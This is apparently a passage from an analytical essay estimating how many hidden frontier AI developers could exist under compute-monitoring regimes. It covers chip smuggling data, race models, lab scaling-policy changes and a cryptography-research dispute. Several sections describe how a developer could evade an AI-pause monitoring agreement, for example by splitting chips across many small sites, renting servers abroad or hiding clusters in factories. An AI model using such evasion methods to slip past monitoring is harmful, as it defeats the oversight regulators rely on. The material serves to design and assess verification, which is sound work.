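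All the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. Nuclear inspectors at first checked only research reactors, and the superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Iraq's case fits this pattern but also shows the risk of starting with a weak system. Governments strengthened the rules only after a war had exposed the gap, and the Additional Protocol took another six years. Nuclear inspectors also have an advantage that AI inspectors would lack, because uranium and plutonium are rare and emit radiation.

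Panda and McKeon (2026) warn in *Trust, but P(verify)* that writers on AI often mix up two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that civilian nuclear work inside a country stays civilian. Arms-control treaties let rival states check limits on each other's weapons, under rules they negotiate for each treaty. A system for monitoring companies' data centres resembles the IAEA's work, so its success would not show that two rival governments could agree to inspect each other.

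Panda and McKeon argue that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has. The convention on biological weapons and Khrushchev's refusal both fit this argument. They add that the more harm a technology could do, the harder governments find it to set aside worst-case scenarios. Air Force intelligence reasoned this way about Soviet missiles, and its estimate for mid-1963 was wrong by a factor of seven.

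Daley examines a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs, and argues that solving one verification problem can worsen another. Limiting what inspectors see protects secrets, as in Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, but it also leaves doubt, which gives domestic opponents a reason to demand closer monitoring. Both pressures affected the test-ban talks.

Daley also sees a limit to the comparison. Some nuclear agreements depended partly on both sides accepting that they were about equally strong and that both were vulnerable. A country that expected a lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to let a rival monitor its progress.

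## How many AI developers could go unseen?

An AI developer counts as a player if it could build a system with a dangerous capability, such as guiding someone through making a biological weapon or improving itself without human direction. This excludes thousands of companies that sell products based on other companies' models. Building such a system requires specialised chips, vast amounts of data, algorithms for training a model on that data, and people who know how to combine them. A developer is hidden if the others don't know that it exists or that it is doing frontier work. It could be an unknown laboratory or a famous company with a secret project.

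Chips are the easiest of these inputs to count, so most estimates start with them. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The research institute Epoch AI converts other chips by comparing their top speeds with the H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026).

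### The developers everyone can see

As of late 2026, the strongest public models come from American labs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five of these labs were using in December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
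| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the leading models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the October 2026 gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months and ranked GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, first among open models.

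By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 public models from a dozen developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco, that probably took at least $10^{25}$ operations to train, about half as many as GPT-4 took. It could not rule out that another 22 models had also reached that threshold. Epoch AI had searched company announcements, performance rankings and download counts, none of which would reveal a developer that publishes nothing.

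The number of large models is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above $10^{26}$ operations by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. It counts only models that become public.

Even well-known laboratories are only partly visible. They have stronger models than the ones they have released, and they rarely disclose how much computing power went into the released ones. Epoch AI sometimes estimates this figure from a model's test scores, but these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

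### How many chips does a project need?

An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, a common rate in training, one chip completes about $3.4 \times 10^{21}$ operations in 100 days. The table shows how many H100s it would take to train three models in that time at this rate.

| Model | Operations used in training | H100s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
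| DeepSeek V4-Pro | about $10^{25}$ | 2,900 |
| GPT-4 | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 6,100 |
| Grok 4 | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | 146,000 |

Grok 4's training run is the largest known to Epoch AI, though newer models may have used more compute. The DeepSeek figure is a rough calculation from the model size and amount of training data that LabIndex lists.

A developer willing to train for longer could use fewer chips. Grok 4's training would need about 40,000 if it were spread over a year. But most of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments and other research rather than training final models, so a project that had to make its own discoveries would need more chips than the table suggests.

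### Secret work by companies and states

A known company could hide a project most easily, because it already has the chips and the staff. A secret project with 50,000 H100-equivalents would have used about 3 percent of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. Outsiders' estimates of that computing power span more than 900,000 H100-equivalents, so outsiders could not detect such a project from them.

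Much of the world's computing power is also used outside the leading laboratories. Epoch AI's figures imply a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which the five laboratories used roughly 28 percent. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent, according to Epoch AI. They rent out much of it and may not know what their customers are training.

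Developers can also rent chips abroad. The OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025) describes Chinese engineers who carried hard drives full of training data to Malaysia and rented servers with advanced Nvidia chips there. Anyone counting chips inside China would have missed this work.

States have more ways to hide a project, but little public evidence suggests that any has hidden a frontier project. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* speculates that China could be using a 1,500-acre military complex, which shows signs of underground construction, to hide a large data centre. The complex might be a good hiding place, but the piece gives no evidence that it contains AI chips.

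Electricity use would not necessarily reveal a secret AI project. A project with 50,000 H100-equivalents would draw between 55 and 80 megawatts, judging by the power use of OpenAI's chips and of one large Amazon data centre. A large electric steel furnace can draw as much, so a state could hide the chips in an existing factory. The Soviet Union kept its huge biological weapons programme largely secret for years, so the lack of public evidence of secret AI projects is weak evidence that there are none.

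The United States and China, the two countries with the most computing power, could each spare 50,000 H100-equivalents. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, so a project of this size would use less than 2 percent of it.

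China also makes its own chips, which do not appear in export records, but it needs more of them to do the same work. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* calculates that 16,000 of Huawei's 910C chips match 5,000 to 5,500 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The resulting smuggling is the best available evidence of how many chips can escape a system of controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

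Epoch AI started from indictments and news investigations covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false reports and undetected smuggling. As a check, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each might sell. The two methods gave central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, but both involve a lot of guesswork. Epoch AI assumed that investigators detect about 25 percent of smuggled computing power, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent.

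Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the reported total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations, and some of the missing chips may not have reached China.

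Later evidence also suggests large flows of diverted chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found further diverted chips in six months of government records and concluded that its count was almost certainly too low.

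Buyers can also conceal who they are. In November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported that both companies were Chinese-owned.

Smuggled chips don't necessarily belong to hidden developers. Reporters found dozens of dealers in China, where the trade is legal, openly selling banned chips, often a few hundred at a time. The Decoder reports that documented plans for 39 data centres in western China called for more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, with no explanation of where these would come from. The smuggling figures therefore show how much computing power can escape export controls, but not how many secret projects exist.

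### Computing spread over many sites

A developer could also divide its chips among many small sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superhuman AI. Governments would monitor every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. A developer breaking the agreement could keep each site below that limit and connect the sites over the internet.

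MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) simulates this method. It finds that the original proposal made cheating too easy because it limited processing power but not memory. Also limiting each unregistered site's memory to that of 16 H100s would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier model and require five times as many sites. MIRI concludes that a cheater would need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, and would be very unlikely to keep them all secret.

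The simulation extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried. The conclusion also applies to frontier models, and a smaller project would be easier to hide. At 16 chips per site, 3,000 H100s would fit into 188 sites, though slow connections between the sites would make training less efficient.

### How much could escape monitoring?

In November 2025, a researcher at MIRI guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under the proposed agreement. For example, owners might hide chips before the agreement took effect or adapt large numbers of gaming chips. The researcher acknowledged that nobody knows the true number, and the range is a personal judgement.

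The top of the range was about 2 percent of the world's stock at the time. Smugglers had probably taken more than that into China alone, but they had to evade only export controls. The agreement would also track existing chips and monitor the factories that make new ones. But the world's computing power has been growing about 2.6-fold a year, so if the same share were hidden at the end of 2026, the top of the range would be about 1.3 million. Once an agreement was in force, the hidden stock should shrink as chips wore out, if few new ones were added.

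A developer also needs people. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and thinks only hundreds of people are critical to frontier work. Ten secret projects with a hundred such people each might therefore need more experts than exist. This limit would matter less if AI systems took over much of the research.

### Research on a few chips

The same MIRI researcher noted that about two thirds of a sample of algorithmic innovations had used less computing power than 16 H100s. The figure comes from a colleague's study, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett listed 36 innovations used to train two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and looked up the computing power reported in the papers that introduced them. The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, needed only eight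 chips, each much slower than the H100.

Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and 15 of those 23, or 65 percent, used fewer than 16 H100s. The 13 innovations without figures are probably not typical, since they include ten of the twelve that took more than $10^{22}$ operations in total. If all 13 had needed more than 16 H100s, the share below that limit would fall to 42 percent.

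However, a small group of chips can do a lot of work if it runs for long enough. Sixteen H100s could perform $10^{22}$ operations in about 18 days and $10^{23}$ in six months. Many of the larger experiments could therefore have been run on 16 chips, but more slowly.

Other limitations make research seem to need less computing power than it does. Barnett counted only the experiments reported in each paper, leaving out failed attempts and later tests on larger models. The study also excludes innovations that companies kept secret. The hardware used for the innovations it covers has roughly doubled every year. If this continues, the typical innovation will need about 1,000 H100s by 2028.

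A monitoring system that looks only for large clusters could therefore miss many people who are making AI training more efficient. Not all of them would be hidden developers, because someone would still need enough chips to turn their ideas into a dangerous model.

### From a stock of chips to a number of projects

The stock of unmonitored chips limits how many projects can run on them at once. If there are $C$ unmonitored chips and each project needs $r$, the number of projects $k$ cannot be more than

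$$k \le \frac{C}{r}$$

rounded down to a whole number. A stock of 100,000 allows at most two projects that need 50,000 each, or ten that need 10,000. The table applies this to both ends of the MIRI researcher's range and to a figure in between. A project with 3,000 chips could train a model like DeepSeek V4-Pro in 100 days, and one with 150,000 could train a model like Grok 4.

| Unmonitored chips | Each project needs 3,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 150,000 |
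|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 33 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 500,000 | 166 | 50 | 10 | 3 |

The number of unseen developers depends as much on how many chips a dangerous model requires as on how many chips go unseen. Nobody knows that requirement, and it changes over time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a project that needs 50,000 chips today would need 6,250 in two years, and 100,000 unseen chips would be enough for 16 such projects instead of two. The halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, so the number of projects could be anywhere from 6 to 55.

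Progress may be even faster for developers catching up with a level that others have already reached. An analysis MIRI published in December 2025 suggests that the computing power they need might fall 60-fold in a year. The 100,000 chips would then be enough for 120 projects after one year.

Small projects may benefit less from better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured gains came from two changes, one of them the switch to transformers, and that the gains are much smaller for small training runs. With only $10^{16}$ operations, all the progress might amount to a factor of 20. But one H100 can perform that many operations in about 25 seconds, so the smaller gains at that scale matter little for a project with thousands of chips. The finding that most gains came from two changes suggests that future progress could come in rare jumps,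 which would make the number of possible projects hard to predict.

These calculations treat the dangerous level of capability as fixed. If a hidden developer is dangerous only when it keeps up with the leaders, it needs more computing power as they use more, and the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A pause would stop that growth but might not stop secret improvements in algorithms.

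Copying a model avoids most of the cost of training. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. At one byte each, they would fit in the memory of 20 H100s. A group that downloaded an open model, or stole a stronger one, could run it on a few dozen chips and use any other chips it had to improve the model. If the copied model already had the dangerous capability, 100,000 chips would be enough for thousands of such groups.

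The number of unmonitored chips gives only an upper limit on the number of projects. The true number could be zero, since the chips may belong to people who have no interest in building a dangerous model, or be scattered among owners who never combine them. Estimating the true number also requires the chance that each possible developer has the motive, staff and data. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 unmonitored chips would allow ten projects, but only four groups are capable of running one, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of doing so. The expected number of projects is then 0.4, and the chance that there are none is 66 percent.

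The limit can also be too low, because it leaves out secret work done on chips that monitors already know about, and because several projects could take turns using the same hidden chips.

A Poisson distribution with a known mean may not describe the number of hidden developers well. Competition for a fixed stock of chips makes the number vary less, because each project leaves fewer chips for the others. A stolen model or a published algorithm makes it vary more, because it helps every possible project at once.

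## How do possible hidden AI developers change the case for restraint?

A developer considering stopping or slowing down can't tell how many hidden developers there are, if any. How much this should affect its decision depends on how AI would do harm. Each project might add its own risk, a single project might be enough to ruin everyone, or the main danger might be that the wrong developer finishes first.

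### Three ways of doing harm

Suppose each active project might independently cause a catastrophe, with a hazard of 0.2, so the chance of surviving $k$ projects is $e^{-0.2k}$. A developer with no rivals raises the chance of survival from 82 to 100 percent by stopping. If three others carry on, stopping raises it from 45 to 55 percent. The gain is smaller because a catastrophe may happen anyway, but it never disappears. If the number of other projects instead follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of three, the gain is slightly larger, at 10.5 percentage points rather than 10.0.

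Now suppose any active project is certain to end in catastrophe. Stopping then helps only if nobody else is active, just as a fishing ban helped only if there were no hidden fleets. If the expected number of hidden projects is $\lambda$, the chance that there are none is $e^{-\lambda}$.

Both results come from one formula. If each project has a probability $p$ of causing a catastrophe, stopping one project raises the chance of survival by

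$$p\,e^{-p\lambda}$$

The table shows how much of the benefit of stopping remains as the expected number of hidden projects rises.

| Expected hidden projects | Each has an 18% chance of ruining everyone | Each is certain to ruin everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 61% |
| 1 | 83% | 37% |
| 3 | 58% | 5% |

If a developer expects three hidden projects, stopping alone adds 11 percentage points to the chance of survival when each project has an 18 percent chance of being fatal, but only 5 points when each is certain to be fatal. People who think any such project would be fatal may therefore gain little by stopping alone, even though they have the most to gain from a general halt.

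The formula assumes that projects fail independently. Suppose instead there is an 18 percent chance that advanced AI is so hard to control that every project ends in catastrophe, and an 82 percent chance that none does. A developer that is alone still gains 18 points by stopping, but gains nothing if even one other project is active. With an expected 0.5 hidden projects, the average gain is 11 points, compared with 17 if the risks are independent.

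People in the field disagree about whether the risks from different developers are separate or shared. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk depends heavily on how each developer builds and tests its systems, which would make the risks largely separate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. If no one is, even careful projects could fail for the same reason.

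Restraint also means giving up a project's benefits. Suppose a project would make the future 15 percent better for its developer if there is no catastrophe, but has an 18 percent chance of causing one. The developer should stop however many others exist, because their risks reduce the value of stopping and of continuing in the same proportion. But the number of others matters if the benefit comes before any catastrophe, as several years of profits would. Suppose the developer values those profits at 0.12, where survival is worth 1. If it is alone, it gains 0.18 by stopping, so it should stop. If there are three others, each running the same risk, it gains only 0.10 by stopping, so it should continue.

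In the third case, the prize goes to whoever finishes first. Suppose the leading developer could launch a powerful system now with a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, or spend another year reducing the risk to 10 percent. With probability $q$, a hidden rival launches during that year. The rival's system has a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, and even if it is safe, the leader values the outcome at only 0.4, compared with 1 for its own success. Launching now is worth 0.7, so waiting is better if

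$$0.9\,(1-q) + 0.2\,q > 0.7, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad q < 0.29$$

If the leader valued a safe success by the rival as highly as its own, it could wait as long as $q$ was below 50 percent. If the rival was also as careful as the leader is now, waiting would be better even if the rival was almost certain to launch first. How much the leader would lose by waiting therefore depends on what the rival would do if it won, as well as on whether the rival exists.

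AI could do harm in all three ways. Several companies could each lose control of a system, one published model could give everyone instructions for a biological weapon, and a government that finished first could dominate the others. Even if we knew the number of hidden developers, the case for restraint would still depend on which danger matters most.

### What a model of an AI race leaves out

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, an early formal model of teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each of $n$ teams has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and $1-e$ to each other team, where $e$ is the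 enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

If no team knows any team's skill, including its own, a team that cuts its safety slightly gains a better chance of winning but takes a larger risk if it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at

$$s = \frac{\mu}{n\,e}$$

or at full safety if this is more than 1. With $\mu$ and $e$ both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five.

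Information about skill can increase the risk. If every team knows every team's skill, the leader takes only as many precautions as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake it. This gives $s = \Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is the leader's margin in skill. With two teams and the same values as before, the average margin is one third and the average risk rises from 50 to 67 percent. A leader with a large margin can still be careful, but two closely matched teams take almost no precautions. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's patent race, firms likewise hurried more when they could see each other's progress.

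Extra teams usually increase the danger, but if enmity is only 0.1 and each team knows only its own skill, adding a third team lowers the risk from 39 to 37.5 percent. The best of three teams is likely to be more skilled than the best of two, so it can take more precautions.

In all these versions, as in Gan's model of a pause, the players know how many of them there are. It is not hard to add population uncertainty to the case in which no team knows anybody's skill. If all the teams have the same beliefs about their number, the level of safety becomes

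$$s = \frac{\mu}{e} \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}[1/n]}{\Pr(n \ge 2)}$$

With $\mu$ and $e$ again equal to 1, the risk is 67 percent when the teams know there are three of them. It falls to 62.5 percent if they think two and four teams are equally likely. But if they go from knowing there are two teams to thinking two and three are equally likely, the risk rises from 50 to 58 percent. As in the lottery contests, more uncertainty around the same average number of teams lowers the risk, while the possibility of additional rivals can raise it.

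The chance of being alone has the largest effect. If a team thinks it equally likely that it has one rival or none, it takes full precautions. It would win three times out of four without cutting corners, so cutting them would mostly increase its own risk of disaster. The scientists racing to publish, by contrast, hurried even when a rival was unlikely, because hurrying only reduced the quality of their work.

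The model also gives all the teams the same beliefs about who is racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments are likely to disagree about the balance of power. One side may then race against a rival that does not think it is in a race.

### "Someone else will build it anyway"

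People who oppose stopping often argue that someone else would build the dangerous system anyway. This argument can be strong without identifying the other developer. Computing power gets past export controls, algorithms improve, and a system that needs a huge company today may need only a small group in a few years. Nobody can prove that no such group exists. The developers who stop are likely to be those most worried about safety, so the ones who remain will be less careful on average. A careful developer that stopped would also lose its influence over the others and its access to the most advanced systems, which it needs for safety research.

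Anthropic itself has made a large part of this argument. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes its warning that if one company paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Downes (2026), commenting on a later essay by Amodei, repeats the company's view that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the missing wider deliberation. Anthropic has also described a possible 2028 in which Chinese companies catch up with or overtake American ones because the United States did not tighten controls on computing power.

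The argument that a careful developer should continue because a less careful rival might replace it is strongest when only the first system matters. Suppose the careful developer has a 20 percent risk of causing a catastrophe, and a rival with a 40 percent risk may take its place if it stops. Stopping then reduces the overall risk only if the chance of being replaced is below 50 percent. When every project adds its own risk, the rival's project is dangerous whether or not the careful developer stops, and the careful developer's project adds to that danger.

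Even if only the first system matters, the rival may not exist. In the earlier example of four capable groups, there was a 66 percent chance that no secret project existed. A developer that treats the worst case as a fact repeats the mistake of the missile gap, and may also create the rival it fears. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and that an American race could provoke it to start. They count war among the dangers, along with being overtaken and losing control of AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, adds that Chinese leaders might respond to an overwhelming American lead by acting before it became permanent.

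Even if a hidden rival exists, it may be far behind. A secret project with only a few percent of a leading company's computing power would probably trail the leaders unless it had stolen a model or found a much better method. The leaders could then slow down somewhat without losing their place. It is hard to say by how much, because leads in AI can be short. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Abiri takes this as a reason not to sacrifice safety for speed, since the lead soon disappears. But it is also a reason to doubt that one country could pause for years and stay ahead.

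The rival's progress may also depend on the leader's. Developers learn from each other's papers, copy what rivals' models can do and sometimes hire their staff. Suppose a rival is six months behind and the leader stops for a year. If the rival didn't rely on the leader's work, it would finish the year six months ahead. If it moved only a third as fast once it had nothing left to copy, it would be two months ahead, and if it could only copy, it would draw level. MIRI suggests that the cost of catching up falls much faster than the cost of frontier progress. This is some evidence that followers benefit from what leaders do, but nobody has measured how far a follower would get alone.

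This dependence can make restraint more valuable than the earlier formula suggests. Suppose each project has an 18 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the leader's discoveries raise the expected number of hidden projects from 0.5 to 1. By stopping, the leader prevents some of those projects as well as its own, which raises the chance of survival by 23 percentage points instead of 17. The effect would be smaller if the discoveries were already public.

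A last difficulty is that every leading developer can use the argument about the others. Each may be right that stopping alone would achieve little, though all of them could achieve a great deal by stopping together. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. Such an effort would address known rivals. The argument about unknown rivals would remain, but it would then depend on there being projects that could keep up without help from any leading company.

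### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. To keep this promise, Anthropic had to know what its own models could do and how good its safeguards were, but it did not have to know anything about other developers.

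Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer was passing a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. That is true if one reckless project is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if each project could cause a catastrophe independently, and one rival had an 18 percent chance of doing so, Anthropic would still have 82 percent as much reason to be careful as it would with no rival.

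In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which dropped the commitment to pause. Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". These competitors were known companies releasing known models. Their competition was enough to end the commitment, so finding every secret project would not by itself have kept it in place.

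Withdrawing a promise can also affect what others do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes outsiders who concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments could be trusted, and asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. A company that can't see inside its rivals' laboratories has to rely partly on their promises, so each broken promise makes it less certain about what they are doing.

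When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

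For this clause to apply, OpenAI has to know what a rival has released and how well the rival has protected it. Neither a rumour nor a hidden developer that releases nothing can trigger it, which keeps false alarms like the missile gap from weakening OpenAI's safeguards. But OpenAI also could not invoke the clause against a company that used a dangerous system only in secret, even if it correctly suspected this. Applying the clause still requires one company to judge another, and a rival's safeguards are much harder to check from outside than whether it has released a model.

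In September 2026 Amodei proposed a plan for the whole industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) has three steps, each of which requires more knowledge of others than the one before:

- Companies give outside evaluators lasting access to their work, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Each has to know whether the others are keeping to them, which the evaluators could help to establish.
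- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

According to Bauschard, the essay also limits how far the democracies can slow down before the third step succeeds to the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Measuring that lead requires knowing how far behind the most advanced Chinese project is, even if nobody has seen that project.

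Even a small chance of a hidden developer can take away most of the time a leader has to slow down. Suppose the best-known Chinese developer is six months behind, but there is a 20 percent chance of a secret project only two months behind. On average, the nearest rival is 5.2 months behind, but a government that wants to be 90 percent sure of staying ahead can slow down by only two months. It could slow down by six if it ruled out the secret project or accepted a 20 percent chance of falling behind.

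Amodei's other recommendations are meant to lengthen the American lead. He asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". One Chinese researcher objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Controls that give American companies time to be careful may also give China a reason to hide its work and refuse inspections.

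In the second part of the essay, published in November, Amodei went further and proposed a law that would make companies wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. In the meantime, Anthropic would try a 14-day wait, and Parekh (2026) reports that it would also delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Neither of Anthropic's steps depends on what a rival does.

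These steps are small enough that a hidden rival would have to be close behind to profit from them. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate that a 14-day wait for every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. They estimate that the six-week training delay would add only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. These are median results from a model with wide uncertainty. If they are roughly right, a company with a lead of several months could keep all of these promises without knowing whether there was a hidden developer a year behind.

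The larger disagreement is over a full pause. Amodei still calls one "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. Both think a Chinese victory would be dangerous, but Amodei treats the possible rival as a reason not to pause at all, while Lifland would pause and wait for evidence that it intends to race before resuming.

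Lifland's plan is less risky if a hidden rival is unlikely or far behind, and it could produce information that racing can't, because China's response to a pause would show something about its intentions. The response would reveal less about secret projects, since a government planning a breakout could negotiate in public and continue in private. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. This view also depends on an estimate of the lead, but the estimate doesn't have to be very exact as long as the precautions are modest.

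### The dispute over cryptography research

The question of whether to stop research that others might continue arose in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. They reported no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

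The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Three days after the government's announcement, the companies issued a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that did not announce a pause. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods. They also pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs".

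In an article that week, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing down. She favoured careful disclosure, but wrote that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so a pause by two companies would not remove them, and anybody with a good enough model could still find them.

Two companies found weaknesses separately, which is some evidence for her view. Suppose a laboratory with such models has either a 10 or a 60 percent chance of finding a serious weakness, and both possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand. If two laboratories tried and both succeeded, the probability that the chance is 60 percent rises to 97 percent. If five tried and three failed without telling anyone, it rises only to 76 percent. The inference applies mainly to laboratories with similar models, and a small hidden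 group might have a much lower chance. The companies have not published the exact dates of their discoveries, which might have shown how quickly a second laboratory can follow a first.

Finding a weakness early leaves time to replace the cryptography. The two companies have brought forward their move to newer standards, which these weaknesses don't affect, from several years away to the first half of 2027. Suppose a hidden attacker has a 5 percent chance of finding the same weakness each month. If the move had taken three years, the attacker would have had an 84 percent chance of finding the weakness before it was finished. If it takes seven months, the chance is 30 percent. Even a 10 percent risk that the companies' research leaks to the attacker would raise this only to 37 percent. Anyone who switches later remains exposed until then, which is a reason to keep the methods secret.

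These numbers support the research that found the weaknesses, but the NSA's reported request concerned further research. The case for further research depends on how many weaknesses remain, how soon attackers would find them, and whether defenders can deal with more of them at once. If defenders already have to replace everything that might be affected, another discovery may add little protection and still create something for a spy to steal. But a discovery that revealed a flaw in the new standards would be extremely valuable if it came before everyone had moved to them.

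In cryptography, hidden rivals can strengthen the case for continuing research because the research helps protect people from them. If there were no possible attackers, a pause wouldn't harm the defenders. Goldwasser's argument therefore doesn't automatically apply to building more powerful AI. Amodei believes that AI systems will be among the best tools for defending against other AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously. Where that is true, the same reasoning holds. But the danger of losing control of a new AI system arises only if somebody builds it, whereas a flaw in an encryption method exists even if nobody looks for it.

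## What verification would reduce the uncertainty, and by how much?

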